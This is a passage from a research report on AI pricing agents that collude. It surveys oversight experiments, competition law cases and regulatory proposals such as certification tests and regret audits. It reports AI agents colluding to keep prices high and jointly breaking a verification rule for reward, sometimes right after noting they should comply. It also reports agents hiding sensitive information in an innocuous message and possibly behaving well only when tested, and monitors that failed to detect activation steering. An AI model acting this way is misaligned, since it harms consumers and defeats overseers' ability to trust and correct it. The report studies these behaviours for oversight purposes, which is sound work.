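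By the end of these runs, the damages took only 4.7% of profit under the profitability prompt, about the same share as the warden's fines. But Garra's penalty was small because prices had already fallen, and it would have grown if the agents had raised them again, whereas the warden's fines might not have. The two experiments also used different models, so the form of the penalty may not explain the whole difference in results.

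A real authority would find Garra's penalty hard to copy. His formula uses the exact competitive and monopoly prices, which an authority would have to estimate. It also deducts an expected penalty every period instead of imposing an occasional large fine. Garra calibrated the penalty's parameters by hand and tested it on one model, and he describes the results as exploratory.

### Adding a competitor

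The random seller in Garra's experiment had the largest effect on prices, without monitoring or punishing anyone. It took customers from the two language models and could not collude with them, because it set its prices without regard to theirs. With this seller in the market, prices were below the new competitive level under both prompts. Garra notes that the result combines two effects, the disruption of coordination and the ordinary pressure of another seller. He also doubts that a regulator should aim for prices that low.

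A new firm that used its own language model might be much less disruptive. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, two patient language models raised prices by 22%, but three raised them by 36%. The increase fell to 11% with four sellers and 3% with five. A third seller may therefore join the collusion, and it could take several more to make coordination difficult. Oversight results from two-seller markets, which make up most of the evidence, may also not hold in larger ones.

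### Blocking prices

An overseer can also intervene before a price reaches customers. Anto and Vazquez compared a revision, which gives the agent one chance to change its price, with a veto, which blocks the price. They tested both on GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-Chat V3.

The veto had about twice the estimated effect of revision, lowering an index of supracompetitive pricing by 0.89 compared with 0.46. But the ranking depended on the model. The veto worked best on Claude, bringing its prices to the competitive level, while revision worked best on DeepSeek and pushed its prices below that level. Neither brought GPT-5.4 mini's prices down to the competitive level.

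Anto and Vazquez attribute these differences to how each model described the overseer's price cap in its notes. GPT-5.4 mini treated the cap as a limit and priced just under it. DeepSeek treated it as a target and cut its price more than it had to. Claude described the lower price as a discovery about the market and did not mention that a regulator had imposed it.

GPT-5.4 mini's approach shows a familiar problem with price caps. If the cap is above the competitive price, an agent can comply fully by staying just below it, and customers still pay too much. A lower cap would help, but the authority would then need to know the competitive price and would be close to setting the price itself. An agent like Claude raises a different concern. If it attributes the lower price to its own search, it may try higher prices again once the overseer has gone, because it never recorded why its earlier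 prices failed.

Because the ranking reverses, an authority that tested a remedy on one company's model could easily choose the wrong remedy for another's. Even a new version of the same model might respond differently.

### Public rules that enforce themselves

In *Institutional AI*, the written constitution failed, but public rules with automatic penalties worked much better. The researchers published a rulebook that listed the states a firm could be in, what would move it from one to another, the sanctions, and how it could return to good standing. One program, the Oracle, looked for evidence of coordination in public market outcomes. Another, the Controller, applied the sanctions and recorded its decisions in a log that nobody could alter. Neither program changed the quantities the agents chose.

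The researchers graded the severity of collusion in each run. The average grade fell from 3.1 without rules to 1.8 with enforced rules, a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations. Severe collusion occurred in half of the 90 runs without rules and in five runs (5.6%) with enforced rules.

This is some of the strongest evidence that sanctions can restrain language models, partly because it covers pairs of models from different providers. It also isolates the effect of enforcement better than the auction experiment does, since the researchers could compare an enforced rule with a written ban. But under the enforced rule, agents could also read a schedule of sanctions, learn about the cases against them, and lose money. It is unclear from the comparison which of these mattered most, or whether the agents would have behaved as well if they had known the rules but the Controller had rarely acted.

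The result also depends on the researchers' measures of collusion, which track how far each firm specialised in one good and how concentrated production was. Two firms can each make both goods and still restrict output to keep prices high, so prices may fall by less than specialisation does. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* points out that profits stayed above competitive levels in this experiment, as they did with the warden.

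These rules were more predictable than the warden's fines. An agent could work out in advance what a choice would cost, whereas the warden decided each fine afresh. This predictability may well have helped, though the experiments used different markets and models.

### Penalties after collusion has formed

Most of these experiments impose oversight from the start, but a real authority will often find a market where agents have been colluding for some time. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied this problem outside a market. Two agents checked each other's programming work over a series of episodes. A rule barred each agent from accepting the other's work without seeing the complete log of how the other had tested it. The logs were always too long for the message channel, so an agent could comply only by rejecting the work. However, agents earned 10 points for each correct verdict,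 and accepting usually earned more points than rejecting. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive when both agents accepted.

The agents colluded in the sense that they jointly broke a rule. Their behavior does not meet Harrington's definition, because neither agent punished the other for following the rule. The rule also made the task nearly pointless, so an agent might have seen ignoring it as common sense.

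Cahyono tested OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, each paired with a copy of itself. For each model, he saved the histories of 15 pairs after they had colluded twice, then resumed each history under different conditions. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
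| **Reward continues** | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| **Reward stops without notice** | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| **Reward stops and agents are told** | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| **Penalty without explanation** | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| **Penalty with an audit message** | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| **Reward stops and both memories are wiped** | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Agents that remembered colluding for a reward usually kept colluding even after a notice that the rewards had ended. Agents with no such memory and no reward always followed the rule. One DeepSeek agent noted in its reasoning that there was no longer a reward and that it should follow the protocol, then colluded anyway.

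The agents kept accepting work after the reason for doing so had gone, but they were not just repeating their earlier verdicts. Cahyono also took histories from before the pairs had colluded, when the agents had mostly been rejecting work, and changed the rule to allow a verdict based on a summary. In 88 of 90 cases, the next verdict was to accept.

The penalty deducted 10 points whenever an agent accepted work without the complete log. This cancelled the reward for correctly accepting good work, so an agent that was sure the work was good had nothing to gain from either verdict, and an agent with any doubt did better to reject it. The penalty still had no significant effect when agents saw it only as a lower score. An audit message that named the violation had a large effect on GPT-6-Luna, whose collusion fell in all 15 histories, but a much smaller effect on the other two models.

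This seems to conflict with Garra's result, in which agents responded to a penalty that nobody had explained. His agents had 300 periods to learn, and each small price cut reduced the penalty a little. Cahyono's agents had only four episodes and could only accept or reject. When an agent has little time to learn, an explanation may matter more than the size of the penalty, at least for some models.

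Replacing one of the colluding agents didn't solve the problem either. Cahyono wiped one agent's memory and left its partner's intact. After the reward stopped, the fresh agent never accepted unverified work, but its partner still did in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. If the reward continued, the fresh agent learned to accept unverified work too. When a fresh GPT-6-Luna agent was paired with an experienced one, the pair colluded within five episodes in half of the runs, compared with 2 of 15 runs when both agents were fresh. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the replacement was a different company's model.

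Two remedies worked on all three models. One was wiping both agents' memories, as long as the reward had stopped. The other was removing the limit on message length, so that agents could send complete logs and no longer had to choose between following the rule and earning the reward. When Cahyono then planted faulty work, agents that had been colluding accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases.

Neither remedy carries over easily to pricing. Wiping memory worked because fresh agents followed the rule by default, but fresh pricing agents often start with high prices, as Gemini's did in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. An authority also cannot remove the conflict between competing and earning more, because collusion is profitable for the firms whenever they can sustain it.

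Cahyono tried to repeat the test with GPT-6-Luna in two markets, one with two sellers setting prices and the other a double auction in which sellers could talk. Neither produced a usable result because fresh agents did not price competitively, so high prices after an intervention could have been either lasting collusion or the model's usual starting point.

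## What competition law forbids and what it leaves legal

Two agents that hold a price of 1.93 only by watching each other's prices probably break no competition law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom. Cartel law in all three depends on how firms arrive at a price, so a high price is generally lawful if each firm chose it alone. Courts must therefore decide when firms that use pricing software have acted together, a question US federal appeals courts first took up in 2025.

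### Agreement in American law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, read these terms together as requiring some form of agreement, such as a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". The agreement must also restrain trade unreasonably. Courts presume that agreements between competitors to fix prices or divide a market are unreasonable, so a plaintiff who proves one need not show that prices rose. For most other agreements, courts weigh the harm to competition against the benefits, a test called the rule of reason.

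Two sellers who agree to charge 1.93 have therefore broken the law even if they then undercut each other down to 1.47.

Conspirators rarely leave a written contract, so plaintiffs can rely on circumstantial evidence. Parallel prices alone do not prove an agreement, because each firm may have been pursuing its own interest. The Third Circuit also looks for "plus factors", which include a motive to fix prices, conduct against the firm's own interest, and evidence of a traditional conspiracy.

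Lawyers and economists use the word "tacit" differently. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit cites another appeals court's observation that an illegal agreement can be tacit, meaning that the firms never put it into words. Tacit collusion in the economist's sense needs no agreement. The Ninth Circuit calls similar conduct that results from observing competitors "consciously parallel", and holds that it does not violate section 1. In practice, it is hard to distinguish a tacit agreement from consciously parallel conduct. If one seller raises its price to invite a rival to do the same, and the rival does, the two have arguably communicated, but courts usually treat this as lawful.

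### Contact in European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms, decisions by their trade associations, and "concerted practices". In a 1972 case about dye manufacturers, the EU's Court of Justice defined a concerted practice as coordination in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, even if they never reach an agreement. In a 1975 case about sugar, the court added that a firm may adapt intelligently to what its rivals do or are likely to do, but may not contact them, directly or indirectly, in a way that influences their conduct or reveals its own plans.

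Parallel prices are weak evidence in Europe too. In a case about wood pulp, producers announced similar prices to their customers at about the same time each quarter. The court held in 1993 that parallel conduct proves a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains it, and found that the way the market worked could explain the prices. The main prohibition in UK law also covers agreements and concerted practices, and the CMA accepts that it applies to predictable pricing algorithms only to the extent that their conduct amounts to one or the other.

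EU law is stricter than American law once competing firms have been in contact. An American firm that hears a rival's pricing plans and says nothing can argue that it never agreed to anything. EU courts presume that a firm that took part in such an exchange and stayed in the market used what it learned, unless the firm proves otherwise.

### Why the law stops there

Donald Turner, a Harvard law professor who later ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, gave the classic defence of the American rule in 1962. He argued that a firm with few rivals cannot sensibly choose a price without considering how they will react, and that a court that told it to stop considering this would be ordering it to behave irrationally.

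In the two-firm market, a court could order each firm to ignore the other's price, but even the competitive price of 1.47 is each firm's best reply to the other's price. If the court instead ordered both to charge no more than 1.47, it would have to estimate costs and demand and revise the order whenever either changed, which is a job for a utility regulator. On a related point, the Ninth Circuit held that antitrust law doesn't require a business to ignore information just because its competitors have it too.

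Richard Posner, then also a law professor, answered in 1969 that firms choose to collude tacitly and would stop if the penalty were high enough. Courts have mostly sided with Turner.

Tolerating tacit collusion costs consumers little if firms find it as hard to learn as the petrol stations in Perth did. Software may have made it easier. The Third Circuit observed that gaps in communication and the cost of checking compliance used to hinder collusion, and that algorithms can now bridge those gaps. It also cited research by Miklós-Thal and Tucker suggesting that algorithms can make collusion harder, because better demand forecasts help a firm identify when customers are willing to pay a lot, which is when it is most tempted to undercut its rivals.

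The argument from software is more persuasive about high prices than about collusion. Language models have reached supracompetitive prices within a few hundred periods, but Tran and Yu found only one prompted model that clearly punished price cuts. Even if tacit collusion has become easy, that answers only half of Turner's case, because a court would still need an order it could enforce. A program is easier to inspect and rewrite than a manager's judgment, so software might eventually make such an order easier to enforce.

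### Software that carries out an agreement

Using software to charge an agreed price makes no difference to whether the agreement is illegal. The CMA calls conduct like that of the British poster sellers Trod and GB eye "unambiguously illegal". It fined Trod £163,371 in 2016, but GB eye was not fined because it had reported the cartel.

Both firms were liable, and the CMA warns that individuals involved in anti-competitive conduct can also face fines, disqualification as company directors or criminal conviction. An authority has to prove the agreement, usually with emails or a participant's confession. The software's settings can support the case if they make it compete less aggressively with one rival than with others, but a rule that matches every rival's price would be consistent with ordinary competition.

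A company that sold both firms a standard program without knowing about their agreement would be hard to hold responsible. It would be easier to hold the company responsible if it helped them coordinate.

### Competitors that share a pricing provider

A provider that serves several competitors can align their prices without the competitors speaking to each other. American lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with the provider as the hub and its customers as the spokes. A court can treat it as price-fixing only if the customers also agreed among themselves, which lawyers call the "rim".

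In *Gibson*, hotel guests sued the software company Cendyn and several hotel operators on the Las Vegas Strip. The hotels had adopted Cendyn's pricing software over about a decade. The software recommended room prices at least once a day, could use rivals' public prices, and had an "autopilot" setting that uploaded its recommended prices automatically. According to the guests, Cendyn advertised that hotels accepted 90% of its recommendations. The guests did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and on appeal they dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed to follow the recommendations.

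The only remaining claim was that the separate software licences together had raised prices, and the Ninth Circuit rejected it in August 2025. Each licence required the hotel to pay and Cendyn to supply software, but left the hotel free to set its own room prices. The judges compared this with several hotels hiring the same market researcher. The hotels would all learn the same facts about guests but would still compete for them. Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

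The comparison with a researcher works only if the software gives each client advice that serves that client alone. Suppose one provider's software advises both firms in the two-firm market. It will end up recommending 1.47 if it seeks each client's best price given the other's, and 1.93 if it maximises their combined profit. In the second case, either client could earn about 7 more in the current period by overriding the recommendation. Clients might accept 90% of the recommendations in both cases, so the acceptance rate is of little use without evidence of what the software maximises.

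The Third Circuit reached a different result in July 2026, in a case about Cendyn's software at casino-hotels in Atlantic City. These guests did allege an agreement among the hotels. They also alleged that each hotel sent Cendyn its current private data on prices and occupancy, and that the software processed it along with competitors' data to suggest rates. The hotels had kept rooms cheap for years to attract gamblers, but their rates then rose while occupancy fell.

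Mondaq's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) describes this as the first time a federal appeals court has let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss. The hotels argued that they could always override the software. But the guests alleged that the software allowed overrides only in cases of "need and extreme circumstances" and scored each hotel on how often it used them. The judges thought that these limits and the scoring, together with the 90% acceptance rate, could support an inference of agreement.

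The ruling also makes such cases easier to start. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Atlantic City Hotel-Casinos* (2026) explains that plaintiffs need not describe how the software uses private data before they can demand documents, and that the hotels could have conspired even though they adopted the software at different times over 14 years.

Mondaq attributes the different outcomes to what the two groups of guests alleged, not to a disagreement about the law. That seems right, since the Ninth Circuit had noted that its analysis might change if Cendyn shared confidential information among the hotels. Neither court decided what the software did. Judges assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, and the Atlantic City guests still have to prove theirs.

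The Ninth Circuit also left open whether a firm restrains trade by independently giving a third party binding control over its prices. The question could matter a great deal for pricing agents, which firms often adopt so that nobody has to approve each price. A related argument has already helped New Jersey, where a federal judge let the state's case proceed because the complaint alleged that all but one of the landlords had largely ceded pricing decisions to their software provider (Koenig, 2026, *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims*).

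### The RealPage settlement

That provider, RealPage, is the largest supplier of commercial rent-setting software for American apartment buildings. The US government and several states sued it in August 2024 and later added six property managers. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out the claims that RealPage and the landlords unlawfully shared private data, that they agreed to use software that aligned their rents, and that RealPage monopolised the market for such software.

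The private data included signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy. By Stigler's reasoning, such data would be useful to a cartel because they reveal the discounts that advertised rents hide. The Department of Justice also objected to "guardrails", rules that overrode the model's normal operation and tended to push rents up.

Under the settlement, which the parties filed in November 2025:

- RealPage generally can't use rival landlords' private data when it recommends a rent. There are narrow exceptions, including one for properties with little history of their own, which can borrow data from a different metropolitan area.
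- It can train its models on private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.
- It can't obstruct landlords who reject a recommendation, and each landlord must choose its own settings for accepting recommendations automatically.
- Any limit on how far the software can change a rent must be the same for increases and decreases.
- A monitor will oversee compliance for three years, and the government can extend this by up to 18 months.

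RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing in its settlement with the Department of Justice, according to Fortune (2025). *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported the judge's approval in May 2026. The final judgment binds only RealPage and the federal government, so the states' claims continue, as *DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't End States' Antitrust Claims* (Perlman, 2026) reported in October. In July, the department also proposed a settlement with Willow Bridge, one of the landlords (*Competitive Impact Statement*, 2026).

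The settlement should make secret discounts harder for rivals to detect, which ought to weaken collusion that depends on detecting them. It still lets RealPage use rents that anyone can look up. If landlords compete mainly through advertised rents, the software can still respond to rivals much as the agents in the two-firm market do.

### Clients who say nothing

A European case shows that customers of a shared provider may become liable by doing very little. Eturas ran a booking system for Lithuanian travel agencies. In 2009 its administrator sent the agencies a message through the system announcing a 3% cap on online discounts, and then changed the software so that agencies had to take extra steps to offer a larger discount.

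The Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that a court may presume an agency took part in a concerted practice if it knew about the message. An agency could rebut the presumption by publicly distancing itself from the cap, reporting it to the authorities, or showing that it had regularly given larger discounts. However, proof that the administrator sent the message did not by itself show that an agency had read it.

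The CMA takes a similarly strict view of shared software. A firm may break UK law if it could reasonably expect the software's recommendations to draw on a competitor's confidential information, even if nobody told it that they did. Pricing consultants can also be liable if they use rivals' confidential data to advise those rivals. The evidence in these cases therefore mostly concerns who supplied the data, who could see it, and what the provider promised its customers. The CMA now offers leniency to firms that exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm, and rewards of up to £250,000 to people who report illegal cartels.

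### New state laws on shared software

California's AB 325 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its definition of a "common pricing algorithm", as quoted by Troutman Pepper Locke, covers any method that two or more persons use and that "uses competitor data" to influence a price. Alston & Bird (2025) notes that competitor data includes public data. Read literally, the definition might cover a language model that two sellers each consult about the other's posted prices.

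The prohibition is much narrower than the definition. It is unlawful to use or distribute such an algorithm "as part of a contract, combination in the form of a trust, or conspiracy" (Morgan Lewis, 2025). Legislators dropped an earlier plan to ban algorithms that rely on competitors' non-public data. The old requirement of an agreement therefore still applies, except that a separate provision prohibits coercing another firm into adopting the algorithm's recommended price (Paul Weiss). Firms that use their own proprietary tools are unaffected.

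AB 325 may matter most at the start of a lawsuit. According to the California Legislature, plaintiffs under the state's antitrust law need only allege facts that make an agreement plausible, not facts that tend to rule out independent action. That could help customers who have seen parallel prices but not the software behind them. A companion law, SB 763, raises the penalties (Pillsbury, 2025).

New York went further, but only for housing. It was the first state to prohibit landlords from using pricing algorithms to set rents, according to Multifamily Dive (2026), and the ban took effect on 15 December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *NY Algorithmic Rent Pricing Ban Goes Into Effect Under New Law*, 2025). Under subsection 3 of the law, a landlord enters an unlawful agreement by knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function". This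 largely avoids the usual problem of proving an agreement, because following the software counts as one.

RealPage challenged the law. On 29 September 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked the state's attorney general from enforcing subsection 3. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test For Personalized Pricing Laws* (2026) explains that the judge treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech, which the US Constitution protects. A law that restricts such speech must fit its goal reasonably well. The judge called the decision a "close call".

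The main problem was that the provision treated software the same whether it used public or private information, which led the court to call it "undiscerning" (Lowenstein Sandler, *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York's Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law*, 2026). As the judge read it, a landlord could break the law by following the advice of a consultant who had merely collected public rents and analysed them on a computer. A separate ban on helping landlords agree not to compete remains enforceable, and private plaintiffs can still sue under subsection 3. On 14 October the attorney general asked the court to reconsider, and RealPage opposed the request later that month (Monterose, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*, 2026).

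If the ruling stands, American states will find it difficult to stop vendors from recommending prices based on public information, which is the only information tacit collusion requires. It's less clear how the reasoning would apply to an agent that sets prices itself, since nobody receives a recommendation.

New Jersey's FAIR Act, which also concerns rents, may be safer from this kind of challenge. It was enacted in July 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. Lowenstein Sandler notes that it focuses on competitors' non-public data and prohibits a software provider from facilitating "parallel pricing" as well as agreements. The ban on facilitating parallel pricing goes beyond the Sherman Act, but it applies to the provider's conduct, not to landlords who happen to charge similar rents.

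### Agents that message each other

If two sales managers exchanged messages proposing a minimum price, as agents did in the simulated auctions, and then kept to it, a court could easily find that they had an agreement. The legal outcome is less clear when no human asked for the messages or read them, and no court appears to have decided such a case.

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare a pricing algorithm to an employee or outside consultant working under the firm's direction and control, and conclude that the firm is liable for what the algorithm does. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the comparison is sensible. A firm that gives an agent a profit target and a way to contact rivals has created the risk of collusion, and can prevent it more easily than its customers can.

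The objection is strongest in American law. A "conscious commitment to a common scheme" seems to require someone who is conscious of the scheme, and the managers may have known nothing about it. Courts hold companies responsible for employees who fix prices, even against instructions, but an employee can consciously commit to a scheme. A court could treat the agents' messages as the agreement and attribute them to the firms, or it could require human knowledge, which would reward firms that avoid finding out what their agents write.

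Much would depend on when the managers learned about the messages. If a manager reads the log and leaves the agents running, the firm has arguably adopted the agreement. Investigators would want the complete messages, the prompts, prices before and after the messages, and records of who could see the logs. They might also need to show that a harmless-looking message had a hidden meaning. The CMA cites an experiment in which AI agents told not to share sensitive information learned to conceal it in a message about the weather.

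Section 1 prohibits agreements, so it does not cover a proposal that the other agent rejects, as when Claude Opus 4.8 turned down its rival George's plan to raise prices. The US Federal Trade Commission can still challenge an unaccepted invitation to collude under a separate statute. In Europe, as *Eturas* shows, a firm whose agent received such a proposal would be safer if it openly rejected the plan or reported it. The firm can do this only if somebody notices the proposal.

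The company that supplied the language model is a less likely defendant than Cendyn or RealPage. It may not know that its customers compete, and if it keeps their data separate, it does neither of the things for which the CMA says pricing consultants can be liable. A vendor that marketed its agents to rival sellers as a way to avoid price wars would have a weaker defense.

### Agents that only watch prices

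Without messages, a shared provider or a human agreement, there is usually nobody to hold liable under cartel law. The plus factors do not help a plaintiff much, because every firm has a motive to charge more and there is no traditional conspiracy to find. A plaintiff could argue that a firm charging 1.93 acted against its own interest, because it could have earned more in the current period by undercutting. The firm would answer that its rival's retaliation would have cost it more than it gained. If that is true, keeping its price high was in its own interest, and this evidence becomes weaker as the collusion becomes more effective.

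The same factor could mislead a court about agents that price badly, such as the four Gemini agents that never changed their price from 3.00. A judge who assumed that firms understand their own interests might mistake such pricing for a sign of conspiracy.

An agent's notes would not settle the matter either. GPT-5.2's plan to match any price cut in the next round reads like a threat, but a shop may lawfully decide by itself to match its rivals' prices. Evidence from outside the market would be more useful, such as an email between competitors about which software to buy or when to start it.

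The table shows how far the current rules reach agents that use only public prices.

| Rule | Status in early November 2026 | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| **Sherman Act, section 1** | In force | Only with an agreement |
| **EU Article 101 and the UK equivalent** | In force | Only with an agreement or concerted practice |
| **California, AB 325** | In force | Shared tools, but only with an agreement or coercion |
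| **New York, subsection 3** | Attorney general can't enforce it for now; reconsideration pending | Landlords who follow software that performs a "coordinating function" |
| **New Jersey, FAIR Act** | Enacted, not yet in effect | Limited, because it focuses on non-public data |
| **RealPage settlement with the US government** | Approved by the court | Doesn't restrict public data |
| **UK market investigations** | Existing power | Possible without proof of an agreement |

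The UK's power in the last row is the most relevant to a legal but monitored market. In a market investigation, the CMA examines why competition in a whole market is working badly. It can then remedy coordination without having to establish whether the firms reached a common understanding, or whether it was tacit or explicit. The remedies change the market but do not punish firms for what they have already done, so a firm that expects an investigation can keep the profit it makes in the meantime.

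The CMA has so far been cautious about using its powers on fully autonomous agents. In its March 2026 statement, it accepted that such agents could "in theory" learn to coordinate without instruction, but it announced no market investigation into pricing agents. For now it advises firms that use language models to test how prompts affect prices and to consider adding explicit instructions against collusion. Such instructions backfired with the small DeepSeek model, so a firm that follows the advice would still need to check the prices its agent sets.

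## Ways to regulate algorithmic coordination

Cartel law requires proof of an agreement, so it doesn't cover two agents that keep prices high only by watching each other. Most proposals to close this gap would drop that requirement, so they need another way to separate harmful pricing from ordinary competition. Some would ban a type of conduct outright, as US law does with price-fixing, and others would judge each case in context.

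### Testing agents before they set prices

Harrington's proposal starts from the fact that a court can observe how a pricing agent reacts to a rival's price cut in a simulated market, but not how a manager would have reacted to a price cut that never happened. Chassang and Ortner describe the proposal as a research programme to define which pricing algorithms are acceptable and when firms should be liable. Harrington's definition of collusion suggests prohibiting agents that punish rivals for undercutting.

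*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes two ways to check an agent. A regulator could inspect the code without running it, or require a mathematical proof that the code meets a published specification. Or it could feed the agent invented market histories and see what prices it sets. Inspection suits fixed rules but works badly for Q-learning agents, whose source code contains no plan to collude because they learn their strategies later. It works even worse for language models, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read as a pricing rule. The regulator would have to test these agents instead.

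A ban on punishing rivals would not affect an agent that sets its price at cost plus 0.93 and ignores its rival. It could also outlaw the common retail practice of matching every price cut in full, which would count as punishment by Tran and Yu's standard. According to Hartline and colleagues, Harrington would reserve outright bans for properties that clearly identify collusion and judge the rest in context. That is sensible, but it gives up much of the certainty that makes a ban attractive.

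*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes a broader test for language models that reason before acting. The regulator would assume that these agents collude until a firm showed otherwise. An examiner would place the agent in simulated markets with copies of itself, with known colluders and with known competitors, then judge it by its prices and profits, not its stated reasons. To pass, the agent would have to price near the competitive level, so one that priced high out of habit would also fail. Low profit would not be enough, because an agent that drives customers away with absurd prices also earns little.

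The tests would have to stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers could not train models to pass them. Each certificate would cover a fixed prompt template, and extra instructions, retraining or changes to the model's internal activations would void it, because even small changes can matter. In the paper's experiments, adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the activations of a small DeepSeek model, a technique called steering, lowered its average price to 1.49. The opposite pattern raised its profit index to 0.78. Seven language models that read the agents' reasoning failed to detect the difference.

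A pricing agent might also detect that it is being tested, compete during the test and collude afterwards, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars kept their emissions low in testing but not on the road. The paper suggests checking the model's activations for signs that it has detected the test, then steering it to behave as if it were not being tested. Vendors of proprietary models may refuse to give the access this would require.

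The test market may also differ from the real one. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, language models priced high or competitively depending on how the researchers connected them to the market. A certificate that covers only one product and one prompt is therefore more believable, but a retailer with thousands of products would need many of them.

### Checking past prices for forgone profit

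An auditor can instead wait until an agent has set real prices and check whether it passed up profit. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) introduced a test of this kind, based on regret. Let $p_t$ be the price a firm charged in period $t$, and $\pi_t(p)$ the profit it would have earned in that period at price $p$ if its rivals' prices had been the same. Its regret over $T$ periods is

$$R = \max_{\sigma}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\pi_t(\sigma(p_t)) - \pi_t(p_t)\big].$$

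Here $\sigma$ is any rule that replaces each price the firm used with another, such as "whenever you charged 1.93, charge 1.66". This is swap regret, which the audit papers call calibrated regret. A firm that always chose the most profitable price for the current period has no swap regret.

Suppose a rival in the two-firm market always charges 1.93. Over 1,000 periods, a firm charges 1.66 in 50 periods chosen at random and 1.93 in the other 950. At 1.93 it sells to about 36 customers per period and earns 33.7, while at 1.66 it sells to about 62 and earns 41.2. The auditor can see that the firm gave up about 7.4 in each of the 950 periods, so its regret averages about 7 per period over all 1,000. If the firm had charged 1.66 only when demand was strong, instead of at random, the auditor could learn little about the other periods from its sales in those.

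A weaker test, known as best-in-hindsight regret, would compare the firm only with the best single price. A firm can pass that test while overpricing. In one example, its rival alternates between 1.93 and a clearance price of 1.20, and the firm charges 1.80 when the rival charges 1.93 and 1.37 when the rival charges 1.20.

| The firm's pricing | Profit when rival charges 1.93 | Profit when rival charges 1.20 | Average |
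|---|---|---|---|
| **What it did: 1.80, then 1.37** | 38.9 | 12.1 | 25.5 |
| **Best single price: 1.60** | 40.7 | 9.7 | 25.2 |
| **Replace 1.80 with 1.66** | 41.2 | 12.1 | 26.6 |

The firm could not have earned more by charging any single price throughout, but it would have earned more by charging 1.66 whenever it charged 1.80, so its swap regret is about 1.1. Hartline, Wang and Zhang strengthen the case for the stricter test by constructing a market in which both sellers have almost no best-in-hindsight regret, even though one manipulates the other into high prices for a substantial share of the time.

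The audit covers both collusion and habit because it measures only forgone profit. A firm that stays at 1.93 for fear of retaliation has the same regret as one that has never thought of cutting its price. Mild overpricing is much harder to catch, because small price changes near a firm's best price hardly affect its profit. Each firm's regret is 7.4 when both charge 1.93, 2.6 when both charge 1.75, and about 0.5 when both charge 1.60.

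This makes the audit hungry for data. In his review, Hartline gives a test that passes firms with regret up to a chosen limit and fails those above twice that limit, with high probability. The number of customers it needs grows with

$$\left(\frac{k\,\bar{p}}{\alpha\,\bar{r}}\right)^{2},$$

where $k$ is the number of possible prices, $\bar{p}$ the highest price, $\alpha$ the smallest probability with which the firm tries any price, and $\bar{r}$ the regret limit per customer. Catching a shared price of 1.60 takes about 200 times as much data as catching 1.93. Even for 1.93, with 15 prices up to 2 and each tried at least 1% of the time, the expression comes to more than six billion customers. It is a worst-case bound that omits a constant, so practical tests may need far fewer, but the method clearly suits a large online marketplace better than a cement plant.

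Firms would also have to experiment with prices. The 2024 version of the audit required an agent to try every price occasionally, and *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* shows how to adapt any good algorithm to do so with little loss of profit or time. Hartline and colleagues dropped the requirement in 2025, partly because shops have harmless reasons to avoid some prices, such as preferring 2.99 to 3.00. For prices the firm never tried, the 2025 test assumes the worst outcome compatible with the data, so a firm that experiments too little can fail even if it is competing.

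An auditor who doesn't know a firm's costs can be fooled. If each unit cost 1.53 instead of 1, the competitive price in the two-firm market would be 1.93, and firms colluding at that price would appear to be competing. In simulations, Hartline and colleagues found that Q-learning agents with supracompetitive prices failed the audit when the auditor had a narrow and accurate range for their costs, but passed when the range extended far above their true costs. The researchers suggest investigating which costs are reasonable for the industry, which brings back some of the case-by-case judgement that the audit was meant to avoid.

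The audit also treats current profit as the only legitimate goal. Chassang and Ortner point out that a new firm may price low to gain experience, and a firm with a backlog of orders may price high because extra work would raise its future costs. An auditor could allow for such reasons, but being too flexible would also excuse a firm that kept its price high to avoid a price war.

Chassang and Ortner would build the same standard into the software. Each firm would run its agent inside a "pricing wrapper", a program that usually charges the agent's recommended price but switches to another when past results show that doing so would have earned more. The regulator would not need to understand the agent. If every wrapper works, rewards and punishments in later periods cannot sustain high prices. This guarantee holds only in the long run, and Chassang and Ortner leave open how long that is in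 a realistic market.

### Whether agents can learn without sharing information

Regulators could also forbid pricing agents from exchanging information, even through the market itself. Hartline and colleagues argued in July 2026 that agents could not learn to compete under such a ban. Their proof uses a game like the following, in which a player chooses one of three actions in each of 100 rounds and the payoffs change without warning halfway through.

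| | Action A | Action B | Action C |
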